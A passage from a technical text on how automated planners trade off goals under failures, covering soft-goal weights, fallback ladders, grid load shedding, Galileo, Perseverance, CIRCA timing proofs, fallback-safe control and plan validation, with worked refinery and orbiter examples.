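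Suppose the orbiter's scientists give a high-resolution picture a value of 10 and a low-resolution one a value of 4. With h high-resolution and l low-resolution pictures, the planner has to maximise 10h + 4l, subject to

h + 0.25 × l ≤ 4 and h + l ≤ 10.

| Pictures | Data sent | Targets seen | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 high | 4 Gbit | 4 | 40 |
| 10 low | 2.5 Gbit | 10 | 40 |
| 3 high, 4 low | 4 Gbit | 7 | 46 |
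| 2 high, 8 low | 4 Gbit | 10 | 52 |

The mixture scores highest because a low-resolution picture yields 16 points per gigabit and a high-resolution one only 10. The planner should therefore get a low-resolution picture of every target before it upgrades any to high resolution. With the 1.5 Gbit left over, it can make two upgrades, each worth 6 points.

This answer depends heavily on valuing a low-resolution picture at 4. At a value of 2, the same mixture would score 36, less than the 40 for four high-resolution pictures. The best plan changes at 2.5. Scientists looking for cracks in an ice sheet, which low-resolution pictures are too coarse to show, should set the value near zero and accept four high-resolution pictures. For mapping cloud cover, a low-resolution picture might be worth 9. The planner can't work out these values from the pictures, so the scientists have to set them for each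 purpose.

Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed that a planner built only for mandatory goals can also handle soft ones. They replace each soft goal with a mandatory goal that the planner achieves at the end of the plan. If the plan has met the soft goal, a "collect" action achieves the mandatory one at zero cost. If it hasn't, a "forgo" action does so at a cost equal to the soft goal's value. The planner still searches for the lowest-cost plan.

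Each of the orbiter's ten targets is split into two soft goals. Taking any picture is worth 4 points and capturing the extra detail is worth another 6, so all ten targets together are worth 100. A plan with two high-resolution and eight low-resolution pictures loses 48 points for the missing detail and scores 52. Taking only four high-resolution pictures scores 40, because skipping six targets entirely loses 60 points.

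Keyder and Geffner tried this on 110 problems with an ordinary planner that looks for good plans without proving them optimal. It found the best plan for nearly nine in ten problems, compared with about three in ten for the best of three planners designed for soft goals. The method also helps with assurance, because operators can see each sacrifice in the plan as an action with a penalty. The planner cannot give up a hard constraint, because hard constraints have no forgo action.

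### When a weight puts a price on overheating

A designer could instead write the example unit's cooling limit into the objective as a penalty, so that the planner always finds some answer. With F in thousands of barrels a day, the objective might be

score = F − w × (heat in MW beyond what the pumps can remove).

Suppose two pumps are running and the weight w is 1. At 80,000 barrels a day there is no excess heat and the score is 80. At 100,000 the excess is 10 MW and the score is 100 − 10 = 90, so the planner keeps the unit at full rate while the column overheats. Every extra 1,000 barrels a day above 80,000 adds 1 point for output and subtracts 0.5w for heat, so the planner will choose full rate at any weight below 2.

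With a weight of 3, full rate scores only 70, so the planner chooses the safe rate. That choice can change without anyone touching a safety setting. If fuel prices rise and someone in the business department doubles the value of throughput, full rate scores 200 − 30 = 170 and the safe rate scores 160, so the planner will overheat the column again.

Weights can also fail when several lesser goals together outweigh a safety goal. On the orbiter, if keeping the battery above its reserve has a weight of 30 and each picture has a weight of 4, eight pictures outweigh the reserve. A huge penalty, like the weight of about 10¹² in the spacecraft filter by McQuinn and colleagues, avoids this as long as the other goals can never add up to anything close. For the example unit, it is simpler to leave the cooling limit out of the score and have the planner compare only plans that respect it.

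### A ladder prepared in advance

Engineers can also decide the reductions beforehand. They write a list of operating levels, from full goals down to a stop or safe mode, and give each level a condition on the state of the equipment. The rule is then

use the first level k whose condition Cₖ holds.

The last level has no condition, so at least one level is always available. The table of pumps and feed rates is one such ladder. A ladder for the orbiter might have four levels: ten high-resolution pictures when the link can carry at least 10 Gbit a day, two high-resolution and eight low-resolution pictures from 4 to 10 Gbit, ten low-resolution pictures from 2.5 to 4 Gbit, and only the top-ranked targets in low resolution below 2.5 Gbit.

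A ladder wastes any capacity that falls between its levels. At 7 Gbit a day, the orbiter would still send two high-resolution and eight low-resolution pictures, worth a total of 52, although it has room for six high and four low, worth 76. In return, engineers can examine each of the four levels, which they could not do for all 59,049 possible daily plans.

Power grids rely on such a ladder when they run short of electricity. If demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency drops below its normal value, 60 hertz in North America. If it drops too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which worsens the shortage. Relays therefore cut off some customers automatically to keep the rest of the grid running. *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a standard from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, requires this and includes "last resort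 system preservation measures" among its purposes. In the north-eastern region, NERC requires companies to follow set frequency thresholds, operating times and amounts of load to cut, so no one has to choose between districts while the frequency is falling.

The thresholds are also set to avoid cutting people off needlessly. TRC's *NERC Recommends Approaches for Underfrequency Load Shedding Programs* puts the first stage typically between 59.5 and 59.3 hertz, with every threshold below the lowest frequency that engineers expect after the largest likely fault. The relays also have to wait briefly before acting. An older north-eastern version, NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (2012), set the minimum delay at 100 milliseconds, or 200 in Québec.

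A ladder can go out of date even if nobody changes it. TRC reports that NERC now wants companies to review their programmes because rooftop solar panels and other generators are connected to local lines. If a line serves 10 MW of demand and its panels produce 6 MW, cutting it off relieves the grid of only 4 MW. The example unit's ladder could also go out of date if the refinery switched to the lighter crude and kept the old feed rates for each number of pumps.

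Engineers can also let the planner shorten a plan that people have already approved. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, consider a plan whose budget has shrunk. The planner looks for the most valuable shortened plan that still works, and it may delete actions but not add or reorder them. Del Toro et al. point out that spacecraft operators may prefer skipping some tasks to uploading an unverified sequence.

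Deleting actions is hard because one action may depend on another. In an example from Del Toro and colleagues, the first action costs 10 and achieves a goal worth 1. The second costs 5 and achieves a goal worth 2, but it needs the first. With a budget of 10, the planner can keep only the less valuable goal. They prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly as plans grow. In their experiments, integer linear programming did better than over-subscription planning at finding the exact answer.

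Restricting the planner to deletions can also make the results less valuable. If operators approved ten high-resolution pictures and the orbiter's link then drops to 4 Gbit, deletion leaves four of them, worth 40 in total. A plan with eight low-resolution pictures would be worth 52, but nobody approved those pictures. Operators can avoid most of this loss by approving a low-resolution plan when they approve the high-resolution one.

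All these methods can choose only among reductions that someone has described. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) calls this the main limitation of over-subscription planning, because people have to list the permitted goals in advance. For example, the orbiter's planner can't choose a medium-resolution picture if no one has defined one.

### Galileo after its main antenna failed

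NASA had to make such choices for its Galileo spacecraft after the main antenna stuck partway open on 11 April 1991, while the spacecraft was on its way to Jupiter. Nilsen and Jansma (2013), in *Galileo's Rocky Road to Jupiter*, write that the main antenna should have sent 134,000 bits a second, while the small backup antenna could send only 10 from Jupiter.

Much of the recovery came from raising the data rate before cutting the goals. Engineers combined several receiving antennas on Earth, which multiplied the rate by 2.5, and improved the receivers and the link's settings. Together these changes raised the rate to about 300 bits a second. More efficient coding and compression on board brought the effective rate to about 4,500 bits a second, or 3.4% of the rate originally planned. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reported a lower raw rate at the time, 160 bits a second.

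The mission team then had to divide what was left. *Galileo mission planning for Low Gain Antenna based operations* describes eleven instruments competing with radio science, navigation and engineering checks for the link, and for space on a tape recorder at each of ten encounters with Jupiter's moons. The planners estimated how much of each resource was available, ranked the observations, estimated what each would need, and then traded allocations within and between orbits. Two of their main numbers were uncertain because they could not tell exactly how well the improved ground stations would perform or how far the new software would compress a given picture.

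The Galileo team completely protected one goal, which was to return data from the probe that would fall into Jupiter's atmosphere. The probe would transmit for up to 75 minutes, with no chance of a second attempt. The orbiter was to record all of the probe's data on tape and keep a compressed and shortened copy in its computer. According to NASA's *Galileo Jupiter Arrival Press Kit* (1995), the orbiter would play the data back months before it began sending pictures from its tour of the moons.

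Pictures were cut the most. Furniss, also writing for FlightGlobal, reported that the number had fallen from a planned 50,000 to 1,500, or 3%, yet NASA expected to achieve at least 70% of the mission's original science goals. Both figures can be right if scientists learn more from the first few pictures of a moon than from the next few hundred. For the same reason, the orbiter's best plan covers all ten targets before adding detail. However, the 70% was NASA's own forecast from before the tour began, and a count of goals doesn't measure how important the missing ones were.

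In October 1995, two months before the Galileo spacecraft reached Jupiter, its tape recorder failed to stop after rewinding. While some engineers looked for the cause, others started redesigning the software to work without a recorder. Furniss reported that working without one would have meant a "minimal number of images". After two weeks, the engineers found that the tape had stuck to one of the heads. They wound the tape so that the damaged stretch would no longer be used, and kept the original plan.

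Galileo shows how much a mission can still accomplish at a small fraction of its planned data rate. It provides little evidence about automatic planners, because people set the priorities and had about four years to prepare, while the example unit's planner has minutes when a pump is down. The people working on Galileo also invented options that were not on any list of alternatives in 1991, such as replacing the flight software to compress data in new ways.

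### Spare energy on Perseverance

Mission staff for the Perseverance rover face the same uncertainty. They can't predict exactly how long an activity will take or how much heating the rover's motors and instruments will need, so they used to add generous margins, and the rover often ended the day with unused time and energy. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes how staff can now mark activities as "optional". The onboard planner runs these only if enough resources remain, usually because earlier activities used less time or energy than predicted.

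In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the activities that staff had planned directly. Using spare energy on the same day matters because the battery may not have room to store it for later. By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days.

The 96% reflects the staff's choice of which activities to list as much as the planner's performance. A rate this high suggests that the staff rarely listed an activity that was unlikely to fit. A longer list would probably have lowered the percentage but might have produced more science. The figures come from the laboratory that built the planner. The 7.7% doesn't measure the value of the extra activities.

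To save computing time, the planner doesn't move an activity after placing it. This resembles the telescope schedulers' one-by-one method, and an activity placed early can crowd out a better combination later. Chien notes that on some days staff have to keep the order of placement in mind.

Optional activities are a cautious way to use soft goals, because the planner makes a safe plan first and then adds the extras. For example, an orbiter with an unreliable link could plan ten low-resolution pictures every day and treat upgrading each one to high resolution as optional. When the link worked well, it would still send all ten in high resolution.

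### Who sets the priorities

Safety engineers should set the hard constraints, and the people who use the results should set the values. On the example unit, a manager could then change the value of a barrel but not the cooling limit. On Galileo, the scientists supplied the values, and Nilsen and Jansma write that frequent, frank discussions with the software developers kept the scientists' wishes within what the link could carry.

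A unit's users may not be the right people to set its values alone. *New Techniques for Meeting New Product Spec and Products Demand* found that the best plan for a single refinery could differ from the best plan for a group of refineries. One refinery's prices conflicted with the group's objectives because its plan had to meet demand for which it got no credit. If the example unit's planner cuts the feed after a pump failure, it may protect the most profitable product when a hospital needs a different one for its generator.

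People also find it hard to state their values. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* assumes that users' preferences are hard to obtain and may not fit a numerical score, so its planner shows users which goals exclude one another and lets them choose. Smith makes a related argument in *Planning as an Iterative Process*, based on the Mars Exploration Rover mission, where planning began before people had settled their goals.

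Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, explain such conflicts with two kinds of goal set. One is a smallest set of goals that can't all be met together, and the other is a smallest set whose removal makes the rest possible. In their example, parents can't both cook dinner and take the children to a match on the same evening, so they have to drop one.

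There can be many of these sets. On the orbiter with a 4 Gbit link, any five high-resolution pictures conflict, so ten targets produce 252 conflicting groups of five. Dropping any six of the ten resolves every conflict, and there are 210 ways to choose the six. An operator needs the summary, "only four of these fit", and a way to ask what it would take to include target 7. In Fouilhé and colleagues' system, a language model translates such questions and their answers, and a conventional planner calculates the conflicts. Untrained users in a pilot study had trouble thinking of questions, so the system also suggests some.

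Soft goals are harder to check when a language model does the planning itself. *U-Define* (2026) tested a system in which people wrote hard and soft rules for such a planner. Participants found the system less useful and less satisfying without the soft rules, but they also reported that it gave weak explanations of how well a plan followed those rules and that its checks were not always reliable. One participant felt that the system offered an opinion instead of an explanation. The participants planned things like family meals and a university's welcome week, where a poor trade-off matters much less than it does on a refinery column.

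An operator or scientist should be able to find out afterwards what the planner gave up. Kortenkamp and colleagues require a satellite that sacrifices goals for safety to do so deliberately and be able to explain the decision. For the example unit, a useful message would be "feed cut to 72,000 because pump 3 has no flow; 8,000 more available if you confirm the feed meter".

### Giving up goals too readily or too late

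A planner with only soft goals can always return a plan, because doing nothing is valid. Keyder and Geffner note that an empty plan has zero cost and never scores below zero. In another group's experiments, a planner that estimated costs poorly found plans that gave up every soft goal. On the orbiter, such a plan would pass every safety check and return no pictures. A planner that returns NIL at least shows that something is wrong, whereas this one would report success. Engineers can prevent this by setting a minimum score, so that if the best plan scores below, say, 30 out of 100, the orbiter reports a fault at its next contact with the ground.

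False alarms can also make a planner give up goals needlessly. The example unit's planner should still cut the feed as soon as a pump's flow reading drops to zero, but a loose connection could make that reading come and go. A planner that followed the reading would swing the feed between 72,000 and 100,000 barrels a day, disturbing the column each time. The rule that only an operator can approve a return to full rate prevents these swings.

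A planner's objective can also include a penalty for changing the previous plan. *Planning & Scheduling with Over-subscribed Resources, Preferences, & Soft Constraints* (2007), a conference tutorial, lists stability, the preference for fewer such changes, among those a planner can weigh. On the orbiter, a stability preference could stop the planner from rearranging the whole day to gain one point. It must never delay a cut that a hard constraint requires.

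A planner that reduces its goals too late has already used resources it needed for the remaining goals. In the example unit, the main concern is reducing the feed before the column overheats. On the orbiter, a delay means fewer pictures. Suppose the orbiter sends each picture soon after taking it and starts the day in high resolution, unaware that its link can carry only 4 Gbit. If it discovers the limit after two pictures, it has lost nothing, because the best plan includes two high-resolution pictures. After three, it has 1 Gbit left, enough for four low-resolution pictures, and the day's value falls from 52 to 46. After four, it has no capacity left and the value is 40.

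The orbiter could avoid this loss by storing both versions of every picture and deciding which to send once it has measured the link. That would take 12.5 Gbit of memory a day instead of 10.

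## Showing that the fallback can be reached in time and is safe

A fallback is a mode or plan that engineers prepare for when the normal plan fails, such as running the example unit at 72,000 barrels a day after a pump failure or putting the example orbiter into safe mode. These fallbacks do not help if the column overheats while the planner is still cutting the feed, or if the orbiter's battery goes flat in safe mode. Engineers therefore have to prove that the equipment can reach the fallback before harm occurs and can then stay there, using only the parts that still work, until someone repairs the fault.

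### The time available on the example unit

Suppose the pressure in the example unit's column rises by 0.02 bar a minute for every megawatt of heat the cooling can't remove, and may rise by at most 1 bar. When one of the three pumps fails at full rate, the excess heat is 10 MW, so the pressure rises by 0.2 bar a minute and reaches the limit in five minutes if nobody acts.

Cutting the feed by 5,000 barrels a day each minute removes 2.5 MW of heat a minute. After four minutes the feed is down to 80,000, the two remaining pumps can carry away all the heat, and the pressure stops rising. The excess averages 5 MW over those four minutes, so the pressure rises during the cut by

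0.02 × 5 × 4 = 0.4 bar.

That leaves 0.6 bar for the time before the cut begins. At 0.2 bar a minute, the cut has to begin within 3 minutes of the failure.

A planner that runs every 5 minutes is too slow. If the pump fails just after the planner has read the instruments, the pressure will have risen by 1 bar when the cut begins, and the rise would peak at 1.4 bar. The average delay is only 2.5 minutes, and the planner would be in time for about three failures in five, so a few successful tests would prove little. The cut should come from software that checks the pumps more often, such as the executive. If the executive checks once a minute and needs up to 30 seconds to confirm the failure and act, the longest delay is 1.5 minutes and the rise peaks at 0.7 bar.

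The limits of authority suggested for this planner let it lower the feed by only 2,000 barrels a day each minute without approval. At that rate the cut takes ten minutes and adds 1 bar by itself, which leaves no time to notice the failure. Engineers would have to approve the faster cut in advance for use after a pump failure.

For an excess of E megawatts and a delay of d minutes, the faster cut gives a peak rise of

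0.02 × E × d + 0.004 × E² bar.

The second term grows with the square of the excess because a larger excess raises the pressure faster and also takes longer to remove.

| Failure | Excess heat | Rise during the cut | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three pumps, at 100,000 barrels a day | 10 MW | 0.4 bar | 3 minutes |
| One of two pumps, at 72,000 | 16 MW | 1.02 bar | Already too late |
| One of two pumps, at 67,000 | 13.5 MW | 0.73 bar | 1 minute |
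| Two of three pumps, at 100,000 | 30 MW | 3.6 bar | Already too late |

Where the table shows "already too late", even an instant cut would break the limit, so the safety instrumented system has to stop the unit. After the first pump failure, running at 67,000 barrels a day instead of 72,000 would reduce throughput but leave a minute to begin a controlled stop if a second failure occurred, provided the feed meter is accurate.

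### Finding every path to failure

CIRCA, the control architecture that guarantees its safety goals before pursuing anything else, does this kind of calculation automatically. Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995), in *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, describe how it starts from the states the system could be in and works out every state that could follow. Its model contains three kinds of change:

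- Events, such as a pump failure, can happen at any moment and take no time.
- Processes, such as pressure climbing to its limit, take at least a known time.
- Actions by the control system take at most a known time.

Whenever a process would end in failure, CIRCA looks for an action that is certain to finish first. If P is the longest interval between checks, C the longest time that a check and the action take together, and D the shortest time to failure, the action has to satisfy

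P + C < D.

The whole of P counts because the event may come just after a check. If the condition holds, the failure cannot happen from that state, and CIRCA removes that failure from the model. The plan is complete when no reachable state leads to failure. If CIRCA cannot complete the plan with the actions it has chosen, it goes back and tries others.

In CIRCA's example of a robot packing parts, putting a rectangular part in the box takes up to 2.7 seconds. CIRCA schedules the check at least every 11.2 seconds, so the robot deals with each part within 13.9 seconds, before the next one can push it off the conveyor belt.

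A complete plan also proves that the system can wait safely for the next one. The plan keeps the system within a set of states from which nothing leads to failure, so it can run for as long as necessary and the planner has no deadline. This matters because nobody can predict how long a difficult search will take. CIRCA changes plans only in a state that the new plan can also handle.

CIRCA originally ignored how likely each event was. *Planning for Murphy's Law* (Musliner and Krebsbach, 1996) argues that probabilities hardly matter when a failure would be catastrophic, and assumes that anything bad will happen "at the worst possible time". If an action can go wrong, the plan has to make every outcome safe. The system therefore reserves time for emergencies that seldom occur. CIRCA recovers some of that time by running optional tasks whenever the guaranteed ones turn out not to be needed.

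The proof depends on the model, because the system has no response to an event the model omits. It also has no time to respond to an event that causes failure instantly. A sensor reading must also stay true until the action that relies on it is over. Musliner and colleagues give the example of a demolition system that checks a building's doors just before it sets off the charges. Someone could walk in after the check. Placing the sensors in a ring several metres from the building solves this, because anyone still outside the ring cannot reach the door before the charges go off.

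Musliner and Krebsbach add that CIRCA had no method for handling situations it could not tell apart. The example unit's plan avoids this problem because it cuts the feed whether the pump or its flow meter has failed.

Sometimes the guaranteed actions don't all fit into the schedule. *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1996) proposes removing the least probable states until the remaining actions fit. The system then has no guarantee in the removed states.

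### Plans prepared in advance

A cache of ready-made plans can cover some of the unlikely states. Atkins, Durfee and Shin (1997), in *Buying Time for Resource-Bounded Planning*, give the example of an aircraft whose landing gear fails on final approach. The normal plan leaves this case out because it is improbable, and an aircraft close to the runway will crash before a planner can produce a new plan. CIRCA therefore retrieves a stored plan to climb and circle the airport. Circling doesn't land the aircraft, but it gives the planner time to try the gear again, lower it by the backup method, or dump fuel and prepare to land without it.

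The stored plans are small because they only have to avoid failure. In *Avoiding Failure via Pre-planned Responses and Time-Bounded Planning*, Atkins, Durfee and Shin (1997) match the response to the time left before failure. If failure could come quickly, the plan has to be in a small cache inside the part of CIRCA that executes plans. If there is a little more time, CIRCA can load a plan from a larger store. It makes a new plan only if failure would be very slow or is impossible, and it sets a time limit for the planner.

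Looking up a plan also takes time. In *Planning and Resource Allocation for Hard Real-time, Fault-Tolerant Plan Execution*, Atkins, Abdelzaher and colleagues (1999) keep a list with one plan for each fault and allow time in the schedule for the longest possible search of it. In their example, an aircraft's computer has two processors, and the tasks of avoiding collisions and holding the course use 92% of their combined capacity. If one processor fails, the same tasks need 183% of the remaining processor's capacity. CIRCA therefore prepares a plan that one processor can run, in which the aircraft declares an emergency so that air traffic control clears the airspace and directs it to land.

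A fault can make a stored plan unusable in other ways. In *Model-Based On-Board Decision Making for Autonomous Aircraft*, Schumann, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) argue that fixed responses such as "land immediately" or "return to home base" are not enough for an aircraft without a pilot. A weak battery may rule out a steep climb, and a broken altimeter may make low flight over rough ground unsafe. Their software uses a model of what each fault prevents to build a plan during the flight, and they flew it on an eight-rotor drone with artificial faults. For the example unit, each stored plan should list the equipment it needs, because a feed cut that relies on a particular valve will not work if that valve is stuck.

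In *Buying Time for Resource-Bounded Planning*, Atkins, Durfee and Shin acknowledge drawbacks of the plan cache. Deciding whether to retrieve a plan or make one takes time, so in the worst case using both methods could do worse than using either alone. And because CIRCA limits planning time only by the need to avoid failure, the aircraft may stay safe but miss its chance to reach its goal.

### Keeping a fallback open at every step

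CIRCA divides the world into separate states, which suits a robot packing parts better than a drone in continuous flight. Engineers often steer drones with model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short distance ahead, carries out only the first step, reads the sensors and plans again.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, use this method to protect against failures of a neural network that interprets camera images. At every step, the controller makes a normal plan and a fallback plan, which have to meet two conditions:

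1. Both plans begin with the same action.
2. The fallback plan ends in a recovery region, whatever the wind and the sensor errors do within their assumed bounds.

A recovery region is a set of states where a simple rule can keep the system safe without the camera. For instance, a drone that has landed in a field no longer needs to detect obstacles. Because both plans share their first action, the drone can take that action and still follow the rest of the fallback plan if the camera fails right after. If the camera keeps working, the controller makes a new pair of plans. The proof requires that a fallback exists at the start and that the monitor never misses a failure.

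In one simulation, the drone had to cross a strip of ground where landing was unsafe, such as a busy road. It slowed down while it could still land on the near side, and crossed once it had a plan for landing on the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed came down in the unsafe strip. Running the example unit at 67,000 barrels a day with two pumps likewise gives up some performance to keep the next fallback within reach.

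Real monitors miss some failures, so the team also tested one on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and rain or snow could make its position estimates badly wrong. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The team used 100 runs to set the monitor's alarm threshold and another 900 to test it. With a permitted risk of 10% per run, the aircraft never left the runway. In more than 80% of the runs where the fallback was triggered, the aircraft would otherwise have failed.

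A 10% risk is far too high for a refinery or a crewed aircraft, and lowering it takes a lot of data. To guarantee a risk of at most δ without raising the alarm all the time, the method needs at least

1/δ − 1

recorded failures of the network. That is 9 failures for a risk of 10%, but 9,999 for a risk of 1 in 10,000. The guarantee also assumes the same mix of weather in service as in the recorded runs.

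Fallback plans must share more than their first step if the system needs longer than that step to choose between them. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) used a fast detector to flag anything unusual and a slower language model to decide whether it was dangerous and where a drone should land. The fallback plans share all the steps the drone will take while it waits for the answer, so every landing site remains within reach. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the site the model chose. It reached the site in 23% of scenarios with the earlier method, which ignored the delay, and in 15% when it planned a recovery only after the alarm.

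The 100% figure counts how often the drone arrived and doesn't measure how well the model chose. In a separate test, the most accurate model, GPT-4, recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies. The proof also requires an upper limit on the model's response time. The simulation assumed 1.5 seconds, but when the team timed GPT-4 reasoning step by step over a network, it took 19 seconds on average. At 2.5 metres a second, the drone would travel about 47 metres in that time instead of about 4. Newer models may answer faster, but engineers still have to show that the limit holds for the slowest response.

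### Staying alive in safe mode

Safe mode on the example orbiter begins by turning the solar panels towards the Sun. Suppose that the radio, heaters and other essential equipment use 100 watts, that the orbiter spends 36 minutes of each 96-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow, and that finding the Sun and turning the panels takes up to 10 minutes. In the worst case, the fault occurs just as the orbiter enters the shadow. The battery then has to supply 60 watt-hours in the shadow and another 17 while the orbiter finds the Sun and turns its panels. To ensure that the orbiter can reach safe mode, the planner must never let it enter the shadow with less than 77 watt-hours in the battery.

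The orbiter can stay in safe mode only if its panels keep the battery charged. If they produce 200 watts, an hour of sunlight leaves 100 watt-hours for charging, and the next shadow uses only 60. If the fault has damaged a panel and cut their output to 150 watts, only 50 watt-hours are left for charging, and the battery loses 10 watt-hours every orbit until it is flat. Engineers should therefore check safe mode against the faults likely to trigger it, and may need a deeper level that also switches off some heaters.

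### When stopping is dangerous

For a robot on the ground, stopping is often the best fallback. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists a safe stop as the first fallback because engineers can verify the braking in advance for every state the robot may operate in. If the robot cannot continue after stopping, it backs up to an earlier position, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over.

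A refinery unit remains hazardous for some time after its feed stops. The furnace and the liquid in the column stay hot and keep producing vapour, so the cooling has to stay on. As the equipment cools, metal contracts and joints can leak, and heavy oil can thicken until it blocks a pipe. Units that depend on the stopped one may also have to slow down or stop.

After a shutdown, operators have to restart the unit with levels and temperatures far from their usual values. The tower at Texas City, for example, overflowed during a start-up. A planner that causes ten shutdowns a year when only one was necessary adds nine start-ups, each with its own risk. This is a good reason to prefer running at a reduced rate when that is safe, but not to delay a shutdown when the pressure is close to its limit.

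Some spacecraft manoeuvres cannot be stopped safely. In 2004, NASA's Cassini probe had to fire its engine to enter orbit around Saturn, and if it had gone into safe mode with the engine off, it would have flown past the planet. The presentation *Challenge* lists the difficulties: a window of about an hour, engines that had been idle for years, a passage through the plane of the rings, and no communication with Earth. Spaceflight Now reported that Cassini would turn its main antenna forward to shield itself from dust, cutting off its telemetry. Help from the ground would have come too late anyway, because the times in NASA's *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline* imply that a signal took about 84 minutes to reach Earth. A reply would have arrived nearly three hours after a fault.

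The engineers reduced the risk beforehand. According to the timeline, the command sequence became active eight days before the burn, and the spacecraft then did as little else as possible. A regulator in the system that pressurised the fuel was faulty, so the engineers had to open a valve only about 70 seconds before ignition. Spaceflight Now reported that they had used this procedure for an 88-minute burn in 1998 and a six-minute one a few weeks before arrival. Cassini entered orbit as planned.

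Engineers call a system fail-operational if it can continue its task after a fault. A lander must be fail-operational because it will crash if it suspends its work mid-descent. Such a system needs spare equipment that is ready when the fault occurs and software that can switch to it without waiting for people.

### NASA's Gateway prototype

*Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (Aaseng, Do and colleagues, 2023) describes prototype software of this kind built for Gateway, a space station that NASA planned to put near the Moon. In the paper's scenario, the station has to fire its engines at a set time. The manoeuvre takes 4 minutes with the main engine and 60 minutes with the weaker backup engines.

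The backup engines have to warm up before they can fire, so every plan starts heating them 90 minutes before ignition, even if the main engine is working. Otherwise, the backup engines would not be ready if the main engine failed ten minutes before ignition.

The main engine has two separate control paths, so it takes two faults to lose the engine. The software treats a fault as temporary and tries up to three times to clear it before counting it as permanent. It also waits for the fault messages to settle before making a new plan, because an early message may show both paths as lost when one is about to recover.

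Changing engines makes the burn longer, which delays the activities that follow it. The station can also leave its normal thermal conditions for only two hours at a time, and must wait ten hours before doing so again, so some later experiments have to move. One of them may then miss the period when a large antenna on Earth is in view. In that case, the planner has to choose between scheduling the experiment during that period and keeping the experiments in their preferred order, and it follows whichever preference people have ranked higher.

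The prototype identified the faults and produced a correct plan in all seven scenarios. The scenarios were fairly easy because each fault had a unique signature, the backup engines never failed, and the planner only had to repair an existing plan. Aaseng and colleagues don't report how long the recovery attempts and replanning took. The tests are therefore good evidence that the software finds the right plan, but not that it would do so in time if the second control path failed a minute before ignition.

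On the example unit, if each attempt to restart the pump takes a minute, three failed attempts in a row would use up all the time available. The pressure would have risen by 0.6 bar, leaving no margin for the feed cut. The planner should therefore cut the feed first and try the pump afterwards.

The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reports that NASA paused Gateway indefinitely on 24 March 2026, and Scientific American's *NASA unveils ambitious new moon base plans* (2026) describes the station as effectively cancelled. The prototype has lost its intended spacecraft, but it runs on a software framework that NASA designed for reuse on other missions.

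### Returning to normal

Going back to the normal plan exposes the equipment to the original fault again, and the fallback may be harder to reach. Suppose the example unit's third pump restarts and the feed goes back to 100,000 barrels a day while the pressure is still 0.5 bar above normal. If the pump fails again, the pressure will rise 0.4 bar during the feed cut, which leaves only 0.1 bar for the delay before the cut begins. It would have to begin within 30 seconds instead of 3 minutes.

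Musliner and colleagues found the same problem in CIRCA. A plan could make the robot stop for an emergency light, start moving again and stop again. Each time, the model returned to a state in which the robot seemed to have its full 30 seconds to respond, although the real deadline was getting closer. They call this an action loop.

Factories have a related problem. *Industry 4.0* (2020), a review of factory control systems, describes designs that switch between central and local control when something disturbs production. It warns of unnecessary switches and of "nervousness", which means switching too often and too fast. One of the designs avoids switching back and forth only because it cannot switch back. The camera-failure method by Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone cannot switch back either. The later version with the language model lets the drone resume its mission, but only after the model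 classifies the anomaly as harmless.

The usual remedy is to make the conditions for leaving a fallback stricter than those for entering it. In the example unit, a single zero flow reading triggers the feed cut. Before the feed rises again, the pump's own meter and the total cooling flow meter should both have shown it running steadily for, say, half an hour. The pressure should be back to normal, and the operator who approves the return should know why the pump stopped. The feed then takes 140 minutes to climb from 72,000 barrels a day to full rate at the planner's permitted pace. If the pump fails again during the climb, there is less excess heat than at full rate and more time to respond.

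Engineers should also count how often the system falls back. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* requires this figure alongside the collision rate, because a robot that is safe only because it keeps stopping is of little use. On the example unit, a pump failure every ten years and a flow-meter failure every five would together trigger the fallback about once in three years. If the fallback is triggered every month, nearly all the activations are false alarms, and operators will be tempted to switch it off.

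## Checking the planning model, the software and each plan

When one of the example unit's three pumps fails, the feed cut works in time only if the pressure rises as slowly as the planning model predicts, the executive checks the pumps once a minute as designed, and the plan contains a large enough cut. Any of these conditions can fail even when the others hold, so engineers check the planning model, the software and each plan separately.

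| What engineers check | Usual methods | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The planning model matches the equipment | Simulation, comparison with measurements | Conditions that nobody simulated or measured |
| The software does what its designers intended | Testing, model checking | Situations outside the tests, and code left out of the checked model |
| The plan obeys the planning model | Plan validation | Anything the planning model gets wrong or leaves out |

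### Replaying a plan step by step

Checking a plan against the planning model is the easiest of the three. A plan validator is a program that checks whether a proposed plan solves a planning problem. Most planning competitions use one called VAL. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), VAL tries to execute the plan, checks that each action's conditions hold when the plan reaches it, and compares the final state with the goal.

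Suppose the example orbiter has 2 Gbit of free memory and its planner wants high-resolution pictures of three targets. The validator would replay the plan like this:

| Action | Condition | Free memory before | Free memory after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph target 1 | 1 Gbit free | 2 Gbit | 1 Gbit |
| Photograph target 2 | 1 Gbit free | 1 Gbit | 0 |
| Send picture 1 and delete it | Picture 1 in memory | 0 | 1 Gbit |
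| Photograph target 3 | 1 Gbit free | 1 Gbit | 0 |

If the planner had scheduled the third photograph before sending the first picture, the validator would have rejected the plan, because no memory would have been free.

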